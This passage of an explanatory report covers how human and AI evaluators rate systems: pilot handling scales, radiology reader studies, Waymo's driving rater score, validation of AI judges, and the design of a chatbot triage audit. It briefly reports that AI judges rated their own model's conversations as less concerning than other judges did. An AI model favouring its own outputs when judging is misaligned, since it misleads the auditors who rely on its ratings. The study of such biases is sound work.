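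However, the average assumes that the steps between scores are equal. Going from 2 to 3 means a little more effort, while going from 9 to 10 means losing control. The scores are *ordinal*, meaning they show order but not distance. Cooper and Harper accepted this and warned engineers not to depend on arithmetic that requires equal steps. McDonnell (1968) wrote more bluntly in *Pilot Rating Techniques for the Estimation and Evaluation of Handling Qualities* that the existing scales had "practically no chance" of equal steps, and surveyed 65 professionals to work out how far apart the descriptions were. Cooper replied that equal steps might not be essential, and that the reasons for large differences between pilots deserved more attention.

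Official standards have been inconsistent about how to combine pilots' ratings. The US military handbook for fixed-wing aircraft uses the median, or middle rating, which depends only on order. ADS-33, an Army helicopter standard that the FAA says has been replaced by a newer document, used the mean. Both set 3.5 as the upper limit for the best level of handling. If three pilots give scores of 2, 3 and 7, the aircraft meets that limit on the median, which is 3, but not on the mean, which is 4. With scores of 1, 2 and 7, it meets the limit on both measures, although one pilot has reported that even adequate performance was unattainable. The handbook also requires the pilots' comments to indicate satisfaction.

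Another criticism is that one number can't show what is wrong. Harris, Gautrey and colleagues (2000), in *The Cranfield aircraft handling qualities rating scale*, developed an alternative with several dimensions and tested it on simulated refuelling and landing. Its scores correlated highly with Cooper-Harper scores but were more consistent when pilots repeated a test, and they gave more information about the causes of poor handling. However, Harris and colleagues ran these trials on their own scale. Pilots who follow Cooper and Harper's instructions already describe the causes in their comments, but comments are harder to compare across pilots, so an auditor assessing many systems might prefer separate scores.

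### Many readers and many confirmed cases

Unlike test pilots, radiologists can often check their judgements against a biopsy or later scan that confirms whether the patient had the disease. In a *multi-reader multi-case study*, many clinicians, called readers, interpret the same set of confirmed cases. When the study tests an AI system, each reader usually interprets every case twice, once with the AI's help and once without, several weeks apart so that they forget the images. Half the readers may start with the AI and half without, so that practice doesn't favour either condition.

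In radiology studies, readers say whether they see disease and how certain they are, and the researchers compare these answers with the confirmed diagnoses. The readers don't have to rate the AI itself. The study can detect when a clinician becomes less accurate with the software, even if they enjoy using it.

Researchers often summarise the results as the *area under the ROC curve*. This is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen case with the disease as more suspicious than a randomly chosen case without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The measure uses only the order of each reader's own scores, so it doesn't matter if one reader is more cautious than another or if the steps on the scale are unequal.

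The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has recommended this design since 2012 for software that marks possible abnormalities on scans. In 2018 it authorised OsteoDetect, an AI system that highlights wrist fractures on X-rays, based partly on a study in which 24 clinicians each read 200 cases. Their average area under the curve rose from 0.84 without the software to 0.89 with it. This means that, when comparing a fractured wrist with a normal one, they rated the normal wrist as more likely to be fractured about 11% of the time with the software, down from 16% without it.

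The analysis must treat both the readers and the cases as samples. A hospital wants to know how the AI will affect other clinicians who examine other patients. For a given reader and case, let the benefit be the reader's accuracy with the AI minus their accuracy without it. Part of this benefit depends on the reader, part on the case, and the rest on their combination and chance. If *R* readers each interpret *C* cases, the variance of the average benefit is:

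V(readers) / *R* + V(cases) / *C* + V(rest) / (*R* × *C*)

A reader who is unusually prone to follow the AI does so across cases, so only adding more readers can average out that tendency. Similarly, one misleading scan can affect every reader, so only adding more cases can average out its effect.

The aneurysm study by Kim and colleagues had this crossed layout, with nine radiologists and 20 scans. To show how the design affects precision, suppose, using invented values, that the variance of the benefit is 0.01 for readers, 0.16 for cases and 0.25 for the rest.

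| Design | Standard error of the average benefit |
|---|---|
| 9 readers, 20 cases | 10.2 percentage points |
| 100 readers, 20 cases | 9.1 percentage points |
| 9 readers, 200 cases | 4.5 percentage points |

Adding 91 readers barely reduces the standard error, because they all see the same 20 patients. An analyst who treated the 180 pairs of readings in the smallest design as independent would calculate a standard error of 4.8 points, less than half the correct figure. The same mistake is easy to make when a few experts rate many chatbot replies, or when many people rate a few replies.

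A study also needs healthy cases and separate figures for each type of error. If Kim and colleagues had counted only the aneurysms found, the AI would have looked purely beneficial for inexperienced radiologists, even though its false marks misled them.

Reader studies usually include a much higher proportion of patients with disease than a clinic would see, because otherwise each reader would need thousands of cases. People miss more when disease is rare, so these studies probably overstate how much disease readers catch in everyday work. The difference between reading with and without the AI may be less affected, but researchers can't assume it stays the same. They also tend to leave out patients whose diagnosis they can't confirm, who may be the patients doctors most need help with. A more accurate reading benefits a patient only if it leads to better treatment, and reader studies don't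 measure whether it does.

### Scoring the plans of a self-driving car

Drivers often have more than one safe option. When a scooter falls in front of a car, for example, the driver might brake or steer around it. A common way to test a driving AI is to measure how far its planned path is from the one the car actually took, but this penalises every reasonable alternative. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Waymo, a self-driving car company, tried to solve this problem with human ratings in *WOD-E2E*. They published 4,021 recorded driving scenes of 20 seconds each. The scenes show unusual events, such as animals on the road or a cyclist losing control. Events of this kind make up less than 0.03% of driving.

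A rater first finds the moment when the driver must decide what to do. Software then generates up to 64 paths the car could follow over the next five seconds and narrows them down to about a dozen. The rater selects three, at least one of which must be appropriate, and scores each from 0 to 10. A path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for each major fault, which means unsafe behaviour, a late reaction or a breach of traffic law. It loses 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. Raters can deduct more if a path has several faults at once.

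These deductions make the rules easy to apply, but their weights are questionable. A path with one safety violation and no other fault would score 8, the same as a path that brakes unnecessarily and makes slow progress, even though Xu and colleagues describe 6 as the minimum for a safe and feasible path. Many of the worst paths did score below 6, so the raters evidently found several faults in them or used their discretion, but the rules don't set the size of the extra deductions. Test pilots avoid this problem because they decide whether the aircraft is controllable before they consider anything else.

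The AI planner never meets the raters. A formula compares its path with the three they scored, three and five seconds into the future. At high speed, the planner gets a path's full score if it is within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways of that path after three seconds, or within 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. At low speed, these limits shrink to half. Outside them, the score falls quickly:

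score = rater's score × 0.1^(*x* − 1)

Here *x* is the planner's distance from the path divided by the limit, in whichever direction makes this ratio larger. At each of the two times, the planner receives the highest of its scores against the three paths. The *rater feedback score* for the scene is the average of the two resulting scores, or 4 if that average is below 4.

Suppose the raters gave a path 10 points. A fast-moving planner is 1.5 metres to the side of it after three seconds and 1.8 metres after five. At three seconds, *x* is 1.5 and the planner scores 10 × 0.1^0.5, or 3.2. At five seconds, it is just within the limit and scores 10. If the other two paths are far away, the planner's score for the scene is the average of these, 6.6.

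The limits are the same whatever is next to the car. If the best path passes a cyclist with 80 centimetres to spare, a planner that drives 90 centimetres closer would hit the cyclist but could still get the full 10 points. A safe path that no rater selected can get the minimum of 4, as can a path that turns the wrong way or one that exactly matches a path the raters scored as 1.

### What supports the driving score?

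Xu and colleagues checked the score by making a series of changes that they expected to improve a planner. The score rose from 7.14 to 7.22 after training on the unusual scenes, to 7.30 with more cameras, and to 7.39 when the planner could generate several answers. Across 19 planners, the new score was only mildly related to the older distance measure. These results suggest that the score rises with sensible improvements and adds something to the older measure, but they don't show that the raters were right about which paths were safe.

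The paper gives neither a figure for agreement between raters nor the number of people who scored each scene. Other research suggests that agreement may vary greatly with the question. In *Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models* (2025), two people labelled images of road junctions. Their kappa was 0.927 for whether there was a stop sign, 0.688 for how heavy the traffic was and 0.325 for how good the visibility was. Waymo's raters had more information, including maps, several camera views and a record of what other road users did next. But judging whether a driver reacted in time seems closer to judging visibility than to spotting a stop sign.

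Without such a figure, small differences between planners are hard to interpret. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reports a score of 8.135 for its system on the hidden test scenes, compared with 8.079 for the best earlier published method. If each of the 1,505 test scenes counted equally, raising 14 of them from the minimum score of 4 to a perfect 10 would account for the whole lead. (The official score averages eleven categories of scene, so the exact number depends on which scenes change.) The average also gives little information about the worst cases. A planner could reach 8.135 by scoring 10 on 69% of the scenes and 4 on the other 31%.

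Developers can also train planners directly on the rater feedback score. Xu and colleagues report that Poutine, a planner trained to maximise this score, reached 7.986, while a similar one trained to minimise distance reached 7.556. They take this as a reason to train on the measure that matters. But such a planner may learn the raters' blind spots along with their good judgement, and would score higher on the test for both.

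The largest gap is between the score and real crashes. The tests are *open-loop*, meaning the planner proposes a path but the car never follows it, so other drivers can't react and a small error can't grow into a large one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say realistic simulation would have cost too much. The score also doesn't give a crash rate per mile, because the scenes come from a tiny, deliberately difficult part of driving.

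Seo and Joa show how an open-loop result can mislead. They tested a planner that writes down its reasoning before it chooses a path. In open-loop tests based on distance from the recorded path, removing the reasoning reduced the planner's error by 3.3%. When the planner drove in a simulator, the version without reasoning passed 243 of 300 scenes, compared with 252 for the original, and caused 21 collisions instead of 13. Each version drove each scene only once, so the difference could be due to chance. Their own system improved on the original in both kinds of test, so open-loop scores still have some use. But an auditor checking for collisions needs to let the system drive, at least in simulation.

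### How the three compare

| | Test flights | Reader studies | Waymo's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task definition | A manoeuvre with numerical standards | The same diagnosis for every reader and case | Five types of fault with fixed deductions, plus the rater's discretion |
| Criterion | None for handling as a whole, but flight data provide a check | Confirmed diagnoses | None, because the ratings themselves become the standard |
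| Training | Test pilots with briefings and practice flights | Qualified clinicians who learn to use the software | Trained raters, but the paper gives few details of the training |
| Link to outcomes | The required score depends on the probability of a failure, but no accepted formula converts scores into accident rates | Shows diagnostic accuracy but not patients' later health | No comparison with real crashes |

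Errors in human judgement have different consequences in each field. If a radiologist misreads a scan, the confirmed diagnosis exposes the mistake. If a test pilot gives an odd score, the pilot's comments, the flight data and a blind repeat may explain it. But if Waymo's raters wrongly approve a dangerous path, every planner that follows it gets a better score, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error.

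Confirmed answers are the best of these checks, but they are available only when a question can be checked or researchers can wait for the outcome. Without them, researchers can still use aviation's precautions. Waymo published ratings for 479 scenes, so blind repeats at the rate test pilots use would mean rescoring between 48 and 96 of them. If a second group of raters scored the same three paths in each scene, Waymo would learn how much its standard depends on which raters set it.

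## Can an AI judge replace or check human evaluators?

Rescoring even a few hundred driving scenes takes people many hours, so auditors increasingly give such work to an *AI judge*, an AI model that scores another system's outputs. AI judges also cost much less. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) paid doctors $65 for a session of about 16 ratings, or roughly $4 per rating. Sunkavalli made more than 110,000 requests to AI judges, nearly all to score school essays, for about $460, or less than half a cent each.

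### Checking the judge against people

To validate an AI judge, researchers usually have several people rate a sample of outputs, combine their ratings into one "gold" label per output, and measure how often the judge matches it. This works if the gold label is right, as it probably is when people compare exam answers with a reference. If the people disagree, researchers still produce one label, by majority vote or averaging, and count the judge as correct when it matches, without checking that the label is right. An auditor who uses an AI judge because the experts couldn't agree therefore gets ratings faster, but has no more reason to trust them than the experts' ratings.

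An AI judge's agreement with people on one kind of rating is also weak evidence that it will agree with them on another. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, used a Gemini model to score 8,830 replies from eight Gemini models for sycophancy, meaning how far they went to please the user. On 73 replies that people also rated, the judge and the people agreed well on whether the chatbot had refused or complied (kappa 0.78), but their sycophancy scores had a rank correlation of only 0.23. The human panel was weak, since it consisted of Keough, three family members and one other person. Keough also chose replies on which the judge's own votes varied, which may have lowered the correlation.

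*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that forms that allow only one answer can also lead to the wrong choice of AI judge. Suppose every clinician thinks a reply could reasonably be rated either safe or unsafe, and 80% choose "safe" when they have to pick one. Judge A also rates both answers as reasonable but picks "unsafe", so it agrees with 20% of the clinicians. Judge B rates only "safe" as reasonable and agrees with 80%. The usual validation favours B, although A's assessment matches the clinicians'. In a test of five commercial models that judged toxicity, the judge chosen by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several defensible ratings. A form can avoid the problem by letting evaluators tick every answer they consider reasonable, or by adding a "maybe".

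### Twenty-seven doctors and one judge

Weilnhammer and colleagues had an AI model play users who each had one of five psychological vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or depression, and one of six aims, such as seeking approval for a risky plan. These simulated users held 810 conversations with nine chatbots. An AI judge scored how concerning each reply was, from 1 to 10. To check the judge, 27 doctors gave 488 ratings to 375 of the replies, each shown with the message it answered. The judge's scores correlated with individual doctors' ratings at 0.49, while ratings of the same reply by two doctors correlated at 0.41.

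These figures suggest that, if the doctors' errors are independent, the judge predicts what doctors in general would say about as well as the average of two doctors does. A single doctor's ratings would correlate with the average of an unlimited panel at √0.41 = 0.64, and the judge's scores would correlate with that average at 0.49 / 0.64 = 0.77. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the correlation for the average of two doctors would be 0.76.

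That estimate favours the judge because the researchers selected replies evenly across its ten score levels, which widens the range of its scores. The judge's lead may also be due to chance, since only 104 replies had ratings from two doctors, which gives the 0.41 a 95% confidence interval of about 0.24 to 0.56. The researchers subtracted each doctor's average before correlating, so the result can't show whether the judge is too strict or too lenient. The results suggest the judge is at least about as consistent with a doctor as a second doctor would be.

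Agreement between the doctors and the judge doesn't show that either is right. The users were simulated, so there were no patient outcomes to check the ratings against. The researchers theorize that seemingly supportive replies can do harm, for instance by validating a paranoid user's suspicions. If the doctors and the judge all overrated warm replies, both correlations would rise. The doctors also saw one exchange at a time, although the study found that risk builds up over a conversation. Only ten gave a specialty, and none of those was a psychiatrist.

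Weilnhammer, a psychiatrist, rated whole conversations and agreed with the judge more closely (ICC 0.73). Because Weilnhammer had helped write the user profiles and choose the risk dimensions, this mainly shows that the judge applies the team's idea of risk. The paper calls the agreement "absolute", but the type of ICC it reports normally ignores differences in how severely raters score.

### Which rater effects recur in AI judges?

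AI judges can also differ greatly in severity. Sunkavalli had 12 AI judges mark 977 Brazilian essays from 0 to 1,000. The average scores of the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart, yet every judge's scores had a correlation of between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human scores. Choosing a judge by its correlation would therefore not have shown whether it was harsh or lenient. On four sets of English essays, severity varied 8 to 15 times as much among the AI judges as between two trained people.

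The direction of the error depends on the task, so a correction worked out on one task can't be applied to another. Eleven of the 12 judges marked the Brazilian essays more harshly than the human reference. In Sachdeva and Boudol's study of hateful comments, all nine models found signs of hatefulness more readily than the median person did, but most did so less readily than expected on the most serious questions, such as whether a comment called for genocide.

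| Rater effect | In AI judges |
|---|---|
| Halo | Present but, as noted earlier, not clearly greater than in trained people |
| Central tendency | On two of four sets of English essays, judges flattered weak essays relative to strong ones; on another set the pattern reversed |
| Question order | Reversing the questions made four of Sachdeva and Boudol's nine models, the least capable ones, significantly slower to call a comment hateful |
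| Sensitivity to the people concerned | The threshold for hatefulness shifted with the group a comment targeted, in 82 of 126 combinations of model and group |

AI judges are noisy too. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that when 12 judges scored the same outputs ten times, at least one rating in five differed from the judge's own most frequent score. Averaging a few repeated scores removes this noise but doesn't change the judge's severity. In Sunkavalli's study, one or two scores per essay were enough for a self-consistency of 0.80, yet on three of the four English sets even the best judge's scores were further from a trained marker's than a second marker's were.

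An AI judge can avoid some human weaknesses. It doesn't tire, and if the auditor sends each output in a separate request, its judgement can't be skewed by contrast with the previous output, or by a long run of harmless cases that raises its threshold for calling an output harmful.

However, a company can replace an AI judge overnight, a problem auditors don't have with human evaluators. All five version changes that Sunkavalli examined shifted the judge's severity, by 19 to 133 points, and one model became unavailable partway through the study. A chatbot could therefore seem to get better or worse from one year to the next because the judge changed. Rescoring the same 20 essays with both versions would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the smallest would take about 100 essays.

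AI judges and people also struggle with different cases. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted one many-facet Rasch model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 news summaries and another to 17 AI judges' ratings. They called a case hard if its ratings remained far from the model's predictions after allowing for summary quality, rater severity and the criterion. Between the three expert raters and the larger AI judges, quality estimates correlated at 0.69 but hardness at only 0.09. Across all raters, factual consistency was hard in 75% of cases for the AI judges and 51% for people, while coherence was hard in 35% for the AI judges and 57% for people.

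Hardness here measures how scattered the ratings are, not whether they are wrong. All the judges were small open models, so other things may be hard for stronger ones. But the result undermines the idea that a judge with a good overall correlation can be trusted on each case. This is a particular concern for safety, where one badly judged reply may matter more than the average of a thousand.

### When may a judge stand in for a person?

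*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares an AI judge with each human rater in turn. For every output, it checks whether the judge or that rater agrees better with the remaining raters, counting ties for both. Suppose the judge does at least as well as one rater, Anna, on 80% of outputs, and Anna does at least as well as the judge on 85%. With an allowance of 10 percentage points for the judge's lower cost, the judge beats Anna if its 80% is significantly more than 75% (85 minus 10). The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters. The test needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 outputs.

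It also needs the same people to rate every output, which rules out studies like the chatbot audit, where each doctor saw only a few. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove this requirement. Their test draws three human ratings per output, replaces one with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. It repeats this with many resampled sets of outputs. By default the judge passes if, in at least 95% of the repeats:

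fall in alpha < 0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

With a human alpha of 0.60, for example, replacing one rating may lower alpha to just above 0.56. About 100 outputs are often enough.

AI judges passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 when each model used its best prompt. Swapping in a judge lowered alpha for 10 of 11 models on a set of chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety. The best evidence for the test comes from a set of photographs with known labels. Eight of the nine judge set-ups that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

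The test becomes meaningless when human raters hardly agree, because the permitted loss grows with their disagreement. Even a judge that answers at random starts to pass when human alpha falls below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test below 0.2. Alpha was 0.147 for the three psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies, so their ratings could not justify replacing any of them. The doctors' ratings could not justify a replacement either, because only eight of the 375 replies had the three ratings the test requires.

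A judge can also pass by siding with the majority. In a simulation where a large and a small group of raters held different views, judges that followed the large group passed at high rates. This is acceptable if the majority is right about a fact, but not if the smaller group applies a legitimate standard of its own. Omar and colleagues suggest testing the judge separately against each group. Passing also doesn't justify replacing the whole panel, because the test replaces only one rating in three, and three scores from one judge would all contain the same systematic error.

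### Dividing the work

*The judge screens and people review.* Experts can then focus on suspicious outputs. Faults are common among these, which should counteract people's tendency to miss rare ones. Reviewers should record their own score before they see the judge's. They must also review some outputs that the judge passed, or nobody will learn what it misses. Suppose 100 of 10,000 replies are dangerous and the judge flags 500, including 80 of the dangerous ones. If people check 300 of the other 9,500, they have a 53% chance of finding none of the 20 that the judge missed. If they find none, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged replies are dangerous, so there could still be about 95.

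Cong and colleagues propose sending human evaluators the cases that humans find easy and AI judges find hard. So far this is only a proposal. Their method for identifying these cases ranks such a case above an ordinary one 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

*People calibrate the judge on a sample.* Here the judge scores everything, and the auditor uses a random sample that people have also rated to correct the total:

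corrected rate = judge's rate overall + (people's rate − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose an AI judge flags 4.5% of all replies, and in a sample of 500, human evaluators flag 6% and the judge flags 4%. The corrected rate is 4.5% plus the 2-point difference, or 6.5%. This correction passes on any error in the human ratings, so those ratings must be accurate in absolute terms. Guerdan and colleagues raise this objection to statistical corrections of this kind.

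Calibration corrects averages much better than individual verdicts. In Sunkavalli's study, with a pass mark of 600, one severe judge wrongly failed 56% of all essays, measured against the human reference. After a correction based on 100 essays, it wrongly failed only 10% but wrongly passed 16%. About a quarter of its verdicts were still wrong, too many for it to decide alone who passes.

*People and the judge rate independently.* An auditor can then investigate every output that either flags. This is the most expensive arrangement because people must rate every output, without seeing the judge's score. Its benefit depends on the two making different mistakes. Suppose people miss 40% of dangerous replies and the judge misses 30%. If their misses are unrelated, 12% of the dangerous replies go unflagged. But if a quarter of the dangerous replies are of a kind that neither recognises, such as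 flattery that feeds a delusion, and their other misses are unrelated, about 26% go unflagged.

A judge may also share blind spots with the audited system. Weilnhammer and colleagues used four of the audited chatbots as judges, and each model rated its own conversations on average 0.9 points less concerning than the other three did. They found no general leniency towards models from the same developer. Keough's judge was slightly stricter with its own generation of models, so the effect isn't universal.

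Weilnhammer and colleagues audited nine chatbots, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also played the users and scored the single replies. They write that their main judges were not among the audited chatbots, but this is true only of the model that scored whole conversations. Claude came out as the safest chatbot, with an average score of 1.02. When OpenAI's GPT-5 replaced it as both user and judge, Claude's average rose to 1.90. This was still below the runner-up's 3.02, but that score came from the original judge, so the two averages are not directly comparable.

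Adding a second AI judge is a weak remedy. The conversation scores from Anthropic's and OpenAI's judges correlated at 0.91, which could mean that both are accurate or that similar training has given them similar errors. To find out which, an auditor needs outputs whose faults have been established independently of the judges, including the kinds of faults the audited system tends to produce.

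## How should an audit that relies on human judgement be designed?

Outputs with known faults can test human evaluators as well as AI judges, but the auditor has to prepare them, like most other safeguards, before anyone starts rating. A hypothetical example shows how these safeguards fit together. A regional health service wants to put a chatbot on its website. The chatbot reads a patient's description of their symptoms and advises them to call an ambulance, see a clinician today, book a routine appointment or stay at home.

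### Settling the claim first

An auditor can judge evidence only against an explicit claim. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) says that such a claim must name the system, the behaviour it must maintain, the conditions and an acceptance criterion. "The chatbot gives safe advice" names only the system. A usable claim would be: "When an adult's symptoms require an ambulance under the service's written triage protocol, version 3 of the chatbot advises something less urgent in fewer than 1% of cases."

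The health service will have other questions too, and they need different evidence.

| Question | Type | Who answers it | Rule fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the chatbot advise an ambulance when the protocol requires one? | Checkable | Clinicians who compare each reply with an answer key | 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% |
| Do patients understand the advice? | Checkable | Laypeople who read a reply and say what they would do next | At least 95% name the right action |
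| How many patients told to stay at home will need emergency admission within a week? | Outcome | Experts who forecast the number until hospital records are available | The forecast determines how closely the service monitors the launch, but cannot earn a pass |
| How many needless ambulance calls are worth accepting to avoid one missed emergency? | Standards | The health service, after consulting patients and ambulance crews | A written limit on needless calls |

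The first question is meant to measure agreement with the protocol. If the form asked about "safety" instead, evaluators might do what Müller's railway volunteers did and judge an error more harshly when the patient seemed closer to death.

Two emergency physicians write the answer key by applying the protocol to each case before they see the chatbot's reply. The auditor separately reports the cases on which the physicians disagree, rather than dropping them, because the chatbot may handle those cases worst.

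Owotogbe and colleagues drew their requirements from 74 publications and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings expressed agreement. The requirements therefore seem sensible to people in the field, but nobody has yet tested whether audits that follow them reach better conclusions.

### Choosing and paying evaluators

Clinicians who do triage should answer the first question, and people without medical training should answer the second, because a doctor can't easily judge what a frightened layperson will understand.

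Asking colleagues to nominate the best clinicians is unreliable. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes a review of six expert panels in which people's rankings of their peers matched years of experience and publication records, but not performance.

The developer should not choose the evaluators or decide whether they get further work. Bentley's clinicians agreed closely about suicide risk, but they all worked for Bentley's employer. An outsider can't tell how much of their agreement came from sharing a workplace, though their ratings aren't necessarily wrong. The health service also has a conflict of interest if it has already announced the launch. An independent auditor could recruit the evaluators, exclude anyone with recent ties to the developer or its competitors, and fix their fees before the results are known.

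Paying evaluators per rating rewards speed, and paying them a bonus for agreeing with colleagues rewards guessing what the majority will say. An hourly fee avoids both problems, although it also pays people who work slowly without being careful. These recommendations rest on reasoning about incentives, not on experiments with people who evaluate AI.

An auditor can calculate the evaluators' workload from the number of conversations and the time needed to read each one. Suppose the audit has 800 chatbot conversations, plus 50 planted ones with known errors. If two clinicians read each conversation and take four minutes each, the readings will take 850 × 2 × 4 / 60 = 113 hours. Ten clinicians could do this in about eleven one-hour sessions each. If the budget covers only 40 hours, they have about 85 seconds for each reading. The auditor should then use fewer conversations and accept a weaker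 conclusion, because rushed evaluators will miss failures and make the chatbot look safer than it is.

### Training and qualifying them

*Frame-of-reference training* comes from research on how managers appraise staff. Trainees rate example performances, compare their ratings with experts' scores and discuss the reasons for any differences. In staff appraisal, the training generally brings ratings closer to the experts' scores. Those scores usually define accuracy, so the training teaches people to apply the experts' norm, whether or not it is right.

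The auditor wants this for the first question, since the protocol is the norm. The training could use a dozen replies, including awkward ones such as "Keep an eye on it, and call an ambulance if it gets worse," which everyone must learn to count as advice to stay at home. On a standards question, the same training could make a disputed norm look like a consensus.

After training, each evaluator takes a test on new replies with known answers. *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) recommends test questions that need the same knowledge as the real ones, have a similar format and are neither easy to guess nor impossibly hard. At least two people who know the subject should review the questions. General medical questions would make a poor test, because an evaluator could know the causes of chest pain and still overlook bad advice in a fluent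 reply.

A short test will sometimes fail good evaluators and pass poor ones. Suppose it contains 20 dangerous replies among many sound ones, and evaluators must catch at least 17. Someone who catches 90% of dangerous replies in the long run will fail about 13% of the time, and someone who catches only 70% will pass about 11% of the time. A longer test would separate them better. The test also needs a limit on false alarms, because otherwise an evaluator could pass by flagging every reply.

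### Scoring the parts before the whole

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony proposed the *mediating assessments protocol* for major decisions, such as whether to buy a company. A team first lists the assessments the decision depends on. People then make each assessment on its own evidence, as independently of the others as possible, and nobody gives an overall verdict until all the assessments are complete. This is meant to stop an early impression from influencing everything that follows.

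The idea of delaying intuition goes back to interviews that Kahneman redesigned for the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers had been forming a general impression of each recruit. Kahneman had them score six traits one at a time, and only then close their eyes, imagine the recruit as a soldier and form an overall impression. He recalled in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that the new scores predicted performance much better than the old interviews had, though far from perfectly. The final impression was about as accurate as the sum of the six scores. This supports delaying intuition rather than banning it, but the evidence comes from assessing army recruits and may not apply to auditing AI.

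In the chatbot audit, evaluators would first record which of the four actions the reply advises, then whether it overlooks a symptom the patient mentioned, then whether it contains a false statement, and finally whether anything else about it worries them. The auditor decides whether to approve the chatbot by applying the rules in the table, which prevent a high score for clarity from compensating for a missed heart attack.

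### Rating alone, then talking

Evaluators should record their answers before they hear anyone else's. Hemming and colleagues use the IDEA procedure ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert studies the problem and makes a private estimate. The experts then see and discuss each other's estimates, and each makes a second private estimate. The analyst combines the second estimates, usually with a simple average.

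The private first round keeps people's errors separate, so the errors can partly cancel out. The discussion lets people share facts, and because the second round is also private, nobody has to back down in public. Hemming and colleagues note that the average of a diverse group's judgements is often at least as accurate as the group's middle-ranked member, and that groups of 5 to 12 capture most of the benefit.

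Two evaluators who disagree about the chatbot's reply can discuss it after both have submitted their forms. If one of them missed a line about blood thinners, it is appropriate for that evaluator to correct the form. The auditor should keep both versions of the form and the reason for any change. If evaluators often change their answers but cannot point to something they missed, the auditor should suspect that they are deferring to a senior colleague.

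### Planting cases with known answers

Because evaluators know they are being tested when they take a qualification test, the auditor also checks their performance during the audit by planting conversations that contain deliberate errors. The auditor tells evaluators that some conversations are planted, but not which ones, and leaves these conversations out of the chatbot's score.

Planting errors also helps evaluators notice rare failures, but Becker and colleagues found that it helps mainly with failures that resemble the planted ones. The auditor should therefore vary the errors. Some planted replies might advise the wrong action, others might ignore a drug the patient mentioned, and others might bury the right advice under four paragraphs of reassurance. Planted replies are harder to recognise by their style if the auditor makes them by altering the chatbot's real replies.

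Suppose the evaluators find two failures among the 400 conversations that require an ambulance and catch 45 of the 50 planted errors. The observed failure rate is 0.5%. If the evaluators miss a tenth of the real failures, as they did with the planted errors, the estimate rises to about 0.56%, which is still below 1%.

With two failures in 400, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1.6%, or 1.7% after the same allowance for missed failures. The claim required 95% confidence in a rate below 1%, so the chatbot has not passed. The developer will point to the observed rate of 0.5%, and an auditor who had not fixed the rule in advance might find that persuasive. The health service can now pay for a larger sample or ask for a better chatbot.

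### Weighting experts by their performance

The outcome question in the table requires a forecast, so it has no answer key. For questions like this, auditors can use the mathematician Roger Cooke's *classical model*. Experts answer the real questions along with test questions whose answers the analyst knows or soon will, and those who do better on the test questions get more influence over the result. Researchers have applied the model to nuclear safety, volcanoes and invasive fish, among other things.

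For the chatbot, a test question might be "Of 2,000 callers whom the service's nurses told to stay at home last March, how many needed emergency admission within a week?" The experts answer each question with three numbers. They should think the true value has a 5% chance of being below the lowest number, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest.

If an expert judges uncertainty well, about one true value in ten will fall outside the range between their lowest and highest estimates. Colson and Cooke calculate the probability that more will fall outside through bad luck. On ten questions, it is 0.07 for at least three true values, 0.01 for at least four, and 0.002 for at least five.

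The full score, *statistical accuracy*, also considers which side of the middle number the true values fall on. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula:

T = 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s* / *p*)

Here *N* is the number of test questions, *p* is the expected share of true values in each of the four intervals (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%), and *s* is the actual share. An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. The score is the probability, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, that an expert with perfect judgement of uncertainty would get a *T* at least this large.

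The second score, *information*, is higher for narrower ranges. It measures how concentrated an expert's answers are compared with an even spread over the whole range the panel considered. The two scores are multiplied to give the expert's weight, which is then scaled so that all the weights add up to 100%. Here are three invented experts who each answered ten questions, with invented information scores.

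| | True values in the four intervals | Statistical accuracy | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 65% |
| Hugo | 3, 2, 3, 2 | 0.014 | 2.0 | 3% |
| Ivy | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.5 | 32% |

Half of the true values fell outside Hugo's ranges, although their narrowness makes them sound the most expert. Ivy judges uncertainty as well as Grace does but gives vaguer answers. The model normally also gives zero weight to any expert whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score on the test questions, so Hugo's weight might fall from 3% to zero.

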